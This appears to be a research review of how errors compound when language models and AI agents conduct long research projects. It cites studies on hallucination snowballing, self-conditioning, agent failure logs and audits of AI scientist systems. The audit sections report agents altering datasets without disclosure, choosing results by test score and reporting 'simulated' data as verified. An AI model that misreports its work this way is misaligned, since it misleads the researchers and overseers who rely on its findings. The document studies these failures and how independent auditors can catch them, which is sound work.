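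The treatment of imperfect checks also assumes that the checks are independent. An error that one check misses 20% of the time would then escape five checks only 0.03% of the time. But copies of one model may all miss the same error, and its chance of being found could then stay near zero however many copies check for it. The product p × s should therefore be calculated for the errors that are hardest to detect, rather than for the average error.

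Brandenberger and colleagues describe the necessary checks as "careful but not too costly", because the number of results each one covers doesn't grow with the size of the graph. But with p at 6/7 and k at 5, researchers re-examine more than four old results for every new one, unless a check stops early or reaches the start of the chain. This may be manageable if a check means rerunning a short script. If it means repeating a training run or judging an argument on which experts disagree, the program would spend most of its effort on old work. The model picks results to check at random, and a program could reduce the work by checking the most important ones first.

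Most checks in the model happen when somebody builds on a result, but people may act on a final report before anyone has built on it. Only the report's own author will then have checked its last step. Even if later work would eventually remove an error there, that doesn't help someone who has to decide this week whether to deploy a model.

### What happens when failed tests go unreported

All of these theorems assume that when a check finds an error, everyone learns of it. If agents check 95% of results and notice 95% of errors, p × s is about 0.9. If they record only half of the errors they find, the effective figure falls to about 0.45, well below 6/7.

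*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2018) models how unpublished negative results affect belief in a single claim. Researchers test the claim repeatedly. A false claim tests positive with probability α, and a true claim tests negative with probability β. Researchers publish every positive result but only a fraction ρ of the negative ones. Readers update their belief by Bayes' rule, as if every test were published, until they are confident enough to accept the claim as fact or reject it.

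With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, a published positive result multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.8/0.05 = 16, and a published negative result divides them by 0.95/0.2 = 4.75. If the claim is false, 100 tests produce about 5 positives and 95 negatives. When researchers publish all of them, the odds of the claim fall almost to zero. When they publish all the positives but only one negative in twenty, readers see about five of each, and even odds rise to roughly 430 to 1 in favour of the false claim. If ρ, the share of negatives published, is below about 9%, each new publication makes readers more confident, on average, in the false claim.

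When tests are less sensitive, more negative results need to be published. With β at 0.4 and strict standards of proof, Nissen and colleagues find that readers will probably accept a false claim unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. Readers in the model almost always accept true claims. For comparison with actual practice, they cite a review of 74 registered antidepressant studies. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive studies as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative studies as negative, and they presented another 5 of the negative studies as if they were positive.

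Demanding more evidence doesn't solve the problem if published results favor the wrong conclusion on average, because readers then see more misleading results before they decide. With a false positive rate (α) of 0.25 and fewer than about 30% of negative results published, stricter standards make readers more likely to accept a false claim. Chance results that might have led them to reject it early then matter less.

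Researchers can also raise the real false-positive rate above the one they report, for example by trying several analyses and reporting only the best. If the real rate is 25% and readers believe it is 5%, the break-even point rises from 9% of negative results to about 59%. AI agents can run many variants of an experiment with little effort. An agent that tries nine independent variants at the 5% level and reports only the best has a 37% chance of a positive result on a false claim. At that rate, belief in the claim rises on average even if agents report every failed study, because they still leave out the failed variants within each study. To prevent this, the program would have to log every variant, and later agents would have to read the log rather than the summary.

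Nissen and colleagues identify two things that could limit the acceptance of false claims. Negative results may become easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance, because they are then more surprising, and in the model this greatly reduces the number of false claims that readers accept. Real claims are also connected to one another, so a false one eventually conflicts with other findings and people have to reconsider it. The model leaves out these connections. They can help an automated research program only if an agent whose result contradicts an accepted one reports the conflict, rather than assuming its own work is wrong and redoing it until the two agree.

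## Do language models repeat and defend their own earlier errors?

An agent that builds on a false result inherits the error and may also become more likely to make new ones. The simplest models of compounding errors leave out this second effect. A language model's earlier output stays in its context and influences what it writes next, and researchers have described two ways this can spread errors. In snowballing, a model makes further false statements that fit an error it has already made. In self-conditioning, a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own past mistakes, even if the new ones don't support the old ones.

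### Answering before reasoning

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is this number prime? Every number was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator both represent a certain state and attend a certain college? The right answer was always no.
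- Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one city to another? The right answer was again always no.

To justify a wrong answer, a model has to invent something specific, such as a pair of factors, a senator or a flight. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

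Zhang and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the order in which the models write. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can do only a limited amount of computation before each one. GPT-4 began its response with "yes" or "no" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT 98%. But testing whether a large number is prime, or tracing a route, takes more successive steps than a model can carry out before its first token. The first word is therefore partly a guess. It stays in the context, and if it is wrong, any explanation that fits it will be wrong too.

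ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17%. Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false claims from the models' explanations and asked the same model about each one in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so most of these claims did not come from a lack of knowledge.

However, the new session both removed the wrong answer from the context and used an easier question, such as whether 10733 is divisible by 3 instead of whether it is prime. Either change could have helped. The percentages also cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the models would have rejected true ones.

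The instruction "Let's think step by step" made the models reason before answering, which eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. When GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. In one attempt, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then chose the one that didn't exist. Reasoning first keeps a model from committing to an answer in its opening word, but a mistake in the reasoning can still cause errors in every later step.

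### How past mistakes affect new work

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mistakes become more common as a task goes on. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

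The scoring separates new mistakes from inherited ones. If a model has the wrong total but adds the next number to it correctly, the turn counts as correct. Accuracy on individual turns still fell as the task went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

A longer context could have caused this decline by itself. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories of the same length that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start because of the context's length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

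Three larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but still did worse as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of models' ability to learn a task from examples in their context, since wrong sums in the history serve as examples of incorrect addition.

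A model's earlier answer can also influence its answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) traces this influence to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier text to the current position. In base models and the smallest instruction-tuned ones, ten heads accounted for all of the influence. In models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten accounted for 28–40%, so switching off a few heads would probably not remove it from a large model.

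### Thinking models and more recent tests

Thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, did much better on the running-sum task. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to complete the task rather than continue the pattern in its context, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. But Gemma 3 models that were only prompted to reason step by step still did worse after a history of errors.

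The test of how thinking affects self-conditioning covered only Qwen3 models, and its task makes old answers easy to ignore. The dictionary and all the words are still in the context, so a model can recompute the total from scratch. An agent that receives only another agent's summary of an experiment cannot recompute the result this way.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found a more persistent problem when they tested 11 proprietary and open-weight models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in the context. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new reasoning contained errors structured like those in the failed attempts. Some models got worse when they repeatedly tried to refine their own answers. These results may differ from the Qwen3 result because a failed attempt contains a line of argument that a model can follow again, while the running-sum histories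 contained only wrong numbers.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested whether a model's success on a problem in isolation predicts its success after earlier errors. Models attempted each problem 50 times with and without those errors in context. On spatial reasoning problems, the correlation between the two success rates was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, which is too low to distinguish from zero. GPT-4.1's score on an isolated problem is therefore little guide to how it will do once there are errors in its context. The correlations don't measure how far accuracy fell, because a model that lost 30 percentage points on every problem would still have a correlation of 1. Stronger models have since replaced all three at the frontier.

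### Does one error cause the next?

Errors can cluster without causing one another. Suppose a model gets 10% of its claims wrong on easy topics and 50% wrong on hard ones, writes about both equally often, and makes each mistake independently. A claim that follows a wrong claim on the same topic is then wrong 43% of the time, compared with 24% after a correct claim, a ratio of about 1.8, because a mistake makes it more likely that the topic is hard.

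Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this ratio in long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with thinking turned off. A Claude model with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. An unsupported claim made the next claim 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model and 2.85 times as likely in the largest. To control for topic difficulty, Chakrabarti then counted only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71. The table gives the results with this control.

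| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

In models above 1.7 billion parameters, the error rate is about 20 percentage points higher after an incorrect claim than after a correct one, and this difference barely changes with model size. The ratio of the two rates does rise with size, and Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in larger models. Above 1.7 billion parameters, however, the ratio rises because larger models make fewer mistakes after a correct claim, so the same 20-point increase is proportionally larger. The smallest model's ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, because its error rate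 after a correct claim was already 74%. Larger models are also more accurate overall. By Chakrabarti's estimates for one set of prompts, the share of unsupported claims rises from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end for the 32-billion-parameter model, and from 63% to about 72% for the smallest.

The control for topic difficulty is imperfect and biases the ratio in both directions. Some mixed answers are still about harder topics than others, which raises the ratio. But selecting mixed answers also lowers it, because an answer with only one supported and one unsupported claim can't contain two unsupported claims in a row.

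In a further experiment, Chakrabarti used a larger model's predictions to restrict the smaller model's choice of words wherever the two models diverged sharply. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. But the earlier false claim stayed in the text while the stronger model guided the smaller one, so the experiment shows that steering can prevent errors without showing that the first error caused the later ones.

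Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report a similar pattern in *The Deterministic Horizon*, for tasks where a model has to track an exact state, such as the order of items in a puzzle. The error rate was 8.9% after an error and 3.1% after a correct step. The errors that followed an error must mostly be new mistakes, because the rate would be close to 100% if inherited wrong states counted. Steps after an error also tend to come later in the reasoning, where errors are more common, but this explains little of the gap. If the error rate rose over 60 steps as fast as Guo and colleagues estimate for GPT-4o, and errors were otherwise independent, the rate after an error would be about 1.1 times the rate after a correct step, compared with the observed 2.9 times. Differences between puzzles or between models could explain more of the gap.

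Planting an error is a better test of causation, because researchers can compare the same model on the same question with and without it, as they did in the running-sum experiment. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a similar test on questions that a model had already answered correctly through step-by-step reasoning. The experimenters changed one step into an error, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model ignored the error and still reached the right answer in 45.3% of cases, corrected it in 26.9% and gave a wrong answer in 27.8%. The last figure was 43.0% under a simpler scoring rule, so the estimate depends heavily on the scoring method. Some of the wrong answers might also have occurred without the planted error, and measuring how many would require repeated runs from the unaltered step.

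Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, planted an error in a simpler task. Qwen3-8B, with thinking disabled, processed a series of records and numbered each one. At around step 100, Serval added ten to the number in the model's last answer. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. This is an inherited error because the model was right to add one each time but started from a wrong number. It kept passing the error on even though its context showed the jump.

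Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes a model makes by itself. A random wrong total is probably easier to dismiss than a plausible argument in the model's own style. To test natural errors, researchers could take a run that went wrong, correct only the first mistake in one copy, and continue both copies many times. Both copies would cover the same topic, so any difference in new mistakes would be an effect of the original error. Researchers would need to judge each new step against its own premises, as in the running-sum task, to avoid counting inherited errors as new ones.

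Even if the observed differences are entirely causal, they may not add many errors. With the rates from Guo and colleagues, 50 steps would contain an average of about 1.64 new mistakes instead of 1.55, because errors are rare and each one affects only the next step. The effect is larger where errors are common. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the rates in the table would raise the long-run share of unsupported claims from 29% to 37%. Self-conditioning could add more errors in long tasks, because accuracy in the running-sum experiment kept falling as errors filled more of the history.

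### Reviewing work in a fresh context

When a model reviews its work in the same conversation, the wrong answer and the argument for it are still in the context and can influence the review. A fresh context contains only what someone puts there, which might be the claim and the original data without the first agent's reasoning or conclusion.

Self-review in the same context has had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told models keeping a running sum to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes during the checks. Removing old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and the fewer it could see, the more it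 improved. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total, but a research agent may need a detail from much earlier.

Finding an error may not be enough to undo its influence. Cheng and colleagues found that failed attempts lowered performance even when the model received external feedback or successfully verified its own work. Fine-tuning and cleaning up the context helped, but neither fully restored performance. Liu and colleagues' reliability guarantee assumes that failed attempts have no such effect, which is more plausible if the program deletes each rejected attempt and restarts from the last accepted result. A short note about what went wrong might preserve some of what the agent could learn from the deleted attempt.

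Correct information from outside can also break the pattern. In another set of 20 runs, Serval put the true count before every message after the planted error, and the model returned to the right number within two steps each time. Serval had the true count, but the right answer usually isn't available to an automated research program. The closest equivalent is a verified checkpoint, a saved version of the work that has passed a check and that the program can return to. Extra context can also do harm. When Serval put irrelevant text before each message, the model lost count in all 20 runs, although it had never done so without the text.

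A fresh context removes the influence of the earlier text, but the reviewer still has the same weights as the model that made the errors. GPT-4 failed to recognise 13% of its own false claims in a new session, even though many needed only a simple check. The 50-step chain in the earlier example needed a check that caught about 95% of errors, so a reviewer that caught only 87% would not be enough.

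Errors that follow other errors may also be harder to detect from a model's own uncertainty. Chakrabarti sampled 25 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers disagreed about each unsupported claim. Disagreement was 28–34% lower for claims that followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run, so a detector that relies on disagreement would be less likely to flag them.

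To measure the effect of a fresh context, researchers would have to ask a model the same question about the same claim with and without the original work in its context. They would also need to include true claims, because a model that rejected every claim would catch every error.

A new session often starts with the conclusion it is supposed to test, because the agent begins by reading saved notes. Even without the notes, a reviewer that also mistakes hedging for deception would reproduce the faulty labels in the earlier example.

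## What happens when AI agents run long research projects?

A research agent runs code, reads files and sees error messages during a long project. This evidence can reveal its earlier mistakes, but the agent may also repeat mistakes already in the project's history. To find out whether agents use the evidence, researchers have begun to read the full logs of agents' runs instead of scoring only the final answers.

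### Where the errors start

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang and colleagues illustrate history error accumulation with a database agent that builds an intermediate table without filtering out deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the totals are too high and nothing in them looks inconsistent.

To study the effect of length, the same researchers extended short, solvable tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. The success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet held up through the first few extensions of the operating-system and database tasks, then dropped sharply. On the web and robot tasks, they dropped almost immediately. If the risk of failure per step were constant, the largest losses would come at the start, so a late drop hints that the risk rises. But one extension can add several steps, so the shape of these curves is hard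 to interpret.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the step containing the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs. Annotators counted a step as a mistake if the agent committed to something that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from a solution. The runs include 1,851 on tasks in a computer terminal, 565 on software repairs and 102 on analyses of biological data. Terminal and software runs average about 30 steps, and the longest have 200, while the science runs average 10. The researchers released 1,423 of the runs as a benchmark called Traverse.

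After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. They never noticed the mistake in 38.5%, and when no error message alerted them, they noticed it in only about one run in seven. The first mistake was an error of reasoning or planning in 46% of cases. In about 43% of the runs that failed, the annotators found no single decisive mistake, only a gradual build-up of weak decisions. Rahman and colleagues call their recovery and detection figures "directional", and the preprint is missing some analyses, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

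In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) also found that errors entered early in failed runs. They had a Claude model read 95 such runs and trace each failure to the earliest fault that led to it. The runs came from six multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a question-answering or programming task. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67% of the run.

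People had already marked a decisive mistake in each of those 88 runs. Claude chose the same step in 40 of them, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, it was usually because a wrong assumption was already in the plan or the list of facts before any agent acted on it. No person independently repeated Claude's labelling, so this comparison is the main evidence that the labels are reasonable.

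### Why the most common errors are often symptoms

Rahman and colleagues used language models to sort 6,967 mistakes by type and judge whether each was new or resulted from an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of these actions were new mistakes, compared with 69% of reasoning errors and 74% of memory errors.

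One false belief can produce many faulty actions. Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that a software library is installed. It runs a command that fails, repeats it, and then tries three variants that fail for the same reason. The log contains five action errors and one reasoning error. A developer who went by these counts might train the agent to write better commands, which would not correct the false belief.

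Earlier mistakes cause a growing share of the mistakes as a run continues. Fresh errors fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. In software runs, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. These differences are much larger than the threefold difference that Guo and colleagues found when models tracked the state of a puzzle. However, they overstate how much one mistake raises the risk of a new and separate one, because a command that fails five times can count as five mistakes and because difficult tasks contain more mistakes of every kind.

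In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the annotators marked the final step as correct. Most steps in any run are correct, and a step that follows logically from a false belief can also count as correct. A reviewer who reads only the end of the log will usually find no error there.

Sometimes no agent produced the final answer. In 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One, a content filter at the model provider crashed the agent in charge, and in 25 of these the surrounding software printed a final answer anyway. Human annotators blamed another agent, mostly the one that browsed the web, in 21 of those 25 runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues found the crashes with a simple text search, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. An automated research program that stored such an answer as a finding would have no derivation to check.

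### How feedback changes recovery

Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks in which they made one. Failing tests exposed errors even when the agents had missed them, and passing tests confirmed the repairs. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of the tasks in which they made a mistake, because they seldom got a clear sign of whether a repair had worked. In the small science sample, agents tended to miss their mistakes and leave them unrepaired.

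The tasks and models also differed between these groups, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. But it is a plausible reason to expect agents to recover from errors less often in research than in programming. For example, code that loads a mislabelled dataset runs without an error message, and a probe trained on that dataset returns a normal-looking score.

Agents may not act on evidence against an error even when they have it. In 68 of the 95 failed multi-agent runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to a suspected problem in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no response fully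 removed the false belief or faulty state. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

All 95 runs in the sample had failed. If an agent had used the evidence to repair its error, the run would probably have succeeded and not been included. Although the study can show that failed runs often contain the evidence needed to correct them, it can't measure how often agents ignore such evidence in general.

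Claude also judged which safeguards could have caught each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of them. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, and a restored agent would have followed it again. A verified checkpoint therefore has to cover the plan as well as the data and code. These findings are judgments based on logs, and nobody reran the systems with the safeguards in place.

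Current models are also unreliable at judging long runs. Rahman and colleagues tested whether six models could find the first mistake in each failed run. The best score was 27% on software runs, 32% on terminal runs and 63% on the much shorter science runs. Detecting whether a run had failed at all was easier, but the models still made many errors. On software runs, Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures. GPT-5.5 caught 82%, but roughly two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed.

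These figures imply very different error rates among accepted results, depending on the judge. Of the 600 software runs in Traverse, 306 (51%) went wrong. If a program kept only the runs that Opus 4.6 approved, about 46% of them would still be wrong. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, about 29% would be wrong, but the program would also discard more than half of the good runs.

Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, did better after training on the human labels. When it picked the best of several attempts by an agent, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a terminal benchmark and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis, which Scout had not seen in training.

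### Audits of AI scientist systems

An AI scientist system takes a research question and produces a finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two well-known open-source examples, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They invented a task so that it could not be in the systems' training data. A model is given a string of coloured shapes and has to classify it by whether it obeys a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles".

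Luo and colleagues tested for data leakage by secretly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test labels. They ran each system 20 times and found no case of a system training on the test labels.

Two AI research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, changed their data without always disclosing it. Agent Laboratory evaluated its model on only part of the benchmark in one run and on a dataset it had made itself in another, and neither paper mentioned this. The AI Scientist v2 reduced or replaced the data in five runs. It reported 100% accuracy in three of them, and its papers sometimes omitted the change. A later agent that built on the 100% figure would be relying on a result from a different dataset.

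**Metric misuse.** Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 could report either of two equally good measures of accuracy, but label noise made results look worse on one of them. Neither system consistently chose the more flattering measure. The order of the instructions affected what Agent Laboratory reported. With one measure listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, and with the other listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used substitutes, such as metrics it had invented. These choices look arbitrary rather than deceptive, but they make results hard to compare when a later project combines them.

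**Selective reporting.** Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both run several versions of an experiment and use a scoring step to choose which one to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave this step five versions, ranked from best to worst on training and validation data, and then reversed only their test scores. A sound procedure would ignore the test scores and make the same choice as before. Across 200 trials, Agent Laboratory chose the best version 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2 fell from 82% to 31.5%, and it chose the worst version 49% of the time after the reversal, which it had never done before.

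Choosing the method with the best test score tends to overstate its accuracy, especially when the test set is small. If five methods are equally good, with a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors, the best of the five will score about half a percentage point too high on 10,000 examples and almost four points too high on 200. An agent that saves time by using a small sample therefore makes this bias worse, and the error carries over to each later project that compares its results with the inflated score.

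Readers of the finished papers can't easily detect any of this. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find the flaws in a balanced set of sound and flawed projects, some of which they had altered by hand. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Adding the code and logs raised its accuracy to 74%, although it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Both systems used models that are now out of date, but the selection bias comes partly from the systems' design, since any model that sees test scores while choosing can be influenced by them.

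### Weak tests and abandoned ideas

Newer agents can do much more of the engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for the conference, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

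The agents needed no human help with the engineering and proposed ideas close to those of the human authors. But they rejected these ideas after testing them on small datasets that they had written by hand or generated. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The papers presented the weak negative results as real findings.

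A negative result from a small experiment can be weak evidence against an idea. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and the experiment would detect a real effect only 30% of the time and report an effect when there is none 5% of the time. After a negative result, the idea still has a 42% chance of being right. An agent that writes "this approach does not work" in its notes is treating that weak evidence as a firm premise for later work.

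False negatives of this kind may be especially hard to correct. In the cumulative knowledge process, researchers discover a false result when they build on it and check the earlier results they depend on. Nobody builds on an idea that the notes describe as a dead end, so nobody checks it in this way.

The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times before they finished, and their own review process never recommended acceptance. These reviews included many of the criticisms that the human authors later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their existing findings rather than designing better experiments.

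Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The grades measure whether the papers were good enough to publish, so they don't give an error rate for individual results.

### When agents ignore their own experiments

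A much larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, most of them in chemistry and materials science, to examine the reasoning behind agents' results. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. In others, the agent had to test competing hypotheses, for example by choosing experiments to identify the ions in a solution before a limited sample ran out.

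The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers classified each step in the agents' logs as, for instance, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief, and recorded which steps drew on which others. In 68% of the logs, an agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53%, an agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it, and in 71%, the agent never changed a belief. In 26%, an agent revised a belief because evidence had refuted it, and in only 7%, an agent ran several independent tests of one hypothesis.

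The 68% is a share of logs, not of evidence, so a single unused result can be enough for a log to count. Some unused results are also harmless. A message that a simulation has started may need no response, unlike a failed test of a hypothesis. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a known procedure, where agents performed best, and lowest, at 60%, in hypothesis-driven tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the classification and was also one of the three models under study. Two experts separately annotated a selection of logs, but they studied how performance declined across types of subtask.

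In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues had agents continue from part of an earlier run. One or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve results in procedural domains, such as training a property-prediction model. In hypothesis-driven domains, agents improved only when they received almost the whole successful run. Restarting a research program from its last sound result may therefore not be enough to prevent further errors in these domains.

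The software around the AI model accounted for only 1.5% of the variation that the researchers' statistical model could explain, compared with 41.4% for the AI model's reasoning ability. But the researchers compared only two simple ways of connecting a model to its tools. Neither included a separate agent to challenge the first one's conclusions, so the result provides little evidence about whether adding one would help.

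### MatHarness and its auditor

MatHarness (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) is built around that arrangement. It is designed for long projects in computational materials science, where one wrong setting can waste weeks of computing. Before launching a large calculation, the system writes out which jobs depend on which others, runs a small trial version, and checks inputs such as the geometry of the simulated surface and the consistency of settings across jobs.

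At set points, an independent Auditor agent checks the work against the approved plan and the claims against the evidence. It can ask for more validation, demand a new plan or reject a claim. The system stores its plans, raw results and failures in one record, along with claims marked as tentative, validated or rejected. It keeps its current interpretation separately and periodically rebuilds it from that record, so that agents don't keep a belief merely because they held it earlier.

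Fei and colleagues tested MatHarness on the open question of how molecules on the surface of copper-zinc catalysts change which metal is exposed there. The project took about two weeks, 13,679 tool calls and roughly 970 hours of GPU time. A fast machine-learning model first predicted that most of the molecules made little difference. Full quantum-mechanical calculations contradicted it in 16 of 17 cases, 14 of which showed less zinc at the surface. The agent then stopped treating the fast model's results as evidence and used them only to decide which calculations to run first.

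The Auditor's most important correction was to the draft paper's main claim, that a molecule called formate draws zinc to the surface on one face of a copper crystal and has the opposite effect on another. The Auditor noticed that the two calculations also differed in how densely formate covered the surface. New calculations at matched densities showed that sparse formate draws zinc to both faces, and that the effect reverses on one of them only at higher densities. Rerunning the original calculations would not have exposed the mistake, because both numbers could be correct even though the explanation was wrong.

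The formal test of the auditing covered only four sound cases and four planted flaws. MatHarness judged all eight correctly, while a language model with no tools and a single turn approved none of the sound cases and caught two of the flaws. With so few flaws tested, MatHarness's true detection rate could still be below 50%. In a separate comparison, giving the system its stored interpretation raised the number of flaws it caught from 10 of 16 to 15 of 16.

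Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the full project only once and did not remove individual safeguards to see which ones mattered. People intervened 16 times, including nine times to approve a choice of direction or handle a problem the system had escalated. Of the 50 main calculations, only 21 met the strict convergence standard. The system kept the other 29 as best-effort results because their energies had levelled off.

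### From one project to the next

These studies examine single runs, or single papers that start from a question people supplied. None follows one system through a series of projects in which it reuses its own conclusions. Their error rates can't simply be multiplied to predict what would happen over ten projects. A later project might expose an earlier mistake, but it might also start from a summary that omits the evidence of that mistake. In most of the failed multi-agent runs, that evidence was in the log, and Luo and colleagues' language-model auditor could barely detect flaws without the logs and code.

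MatHarness gives a small example of how this could happen. Partway through its project, the system split its results into two drafts and later merged them. The final manuscript still describes some of its data as coming from a "companion study", which is the system's earlier draft. Someone who read only the manuscript could think there were two separate studies.

Testing directly whether errors accumulate would require a longer experiment. Researchers could plant a false finding in the first of ten linked projects, give other agents the same projects without it, and compare the two groups' final conclusions. They could also vary whether later agents receive only the earlier papers or the full logs. Repeating the sequence several times would be expensive, since Kirgis and colleagues allowed six days and thousands of dollars for a single project.

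## What happened when human research rested on a false finding?

The record of human science covers much longer periods than the single projects in which researchers have studied AI agents. In a few cases, researchers have worked out what the original mistake was, how far it spread and how it was discovered.

### A reversed sign in five protein structures

In September 2001, Geoffrey Chang and Christopher Roth of the Scripps Research Institute published a structure of MsbA, a protein that moves molecules across bacterial membranes. Transporters of this kind contribute to drug resistance in bacteria and cancers. By the end of 2005, Chang's group had published two more structures of MsbA and two of another transporter, EmrE, but all five structures were wrong.

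Crystallographers work out the positions of a protein's atoms by sending X-rays through a crystal of the protein and measuring the pattern of scattered spots. The spots come in pairs, and slight differences in brightness within each pair, called anomalous differences, help distinguish the molecule from its mirror image. Ma and Chang (2007), in *Retraction for Ma and Chang, Structure of the multidrug resistance efflux transporter*, traced the error in their structure to an in-house program that reversed the sign of these differences. The calculation then produced a mirror image of the true map, and Chang's group fitted a protein of normal geometry into it.

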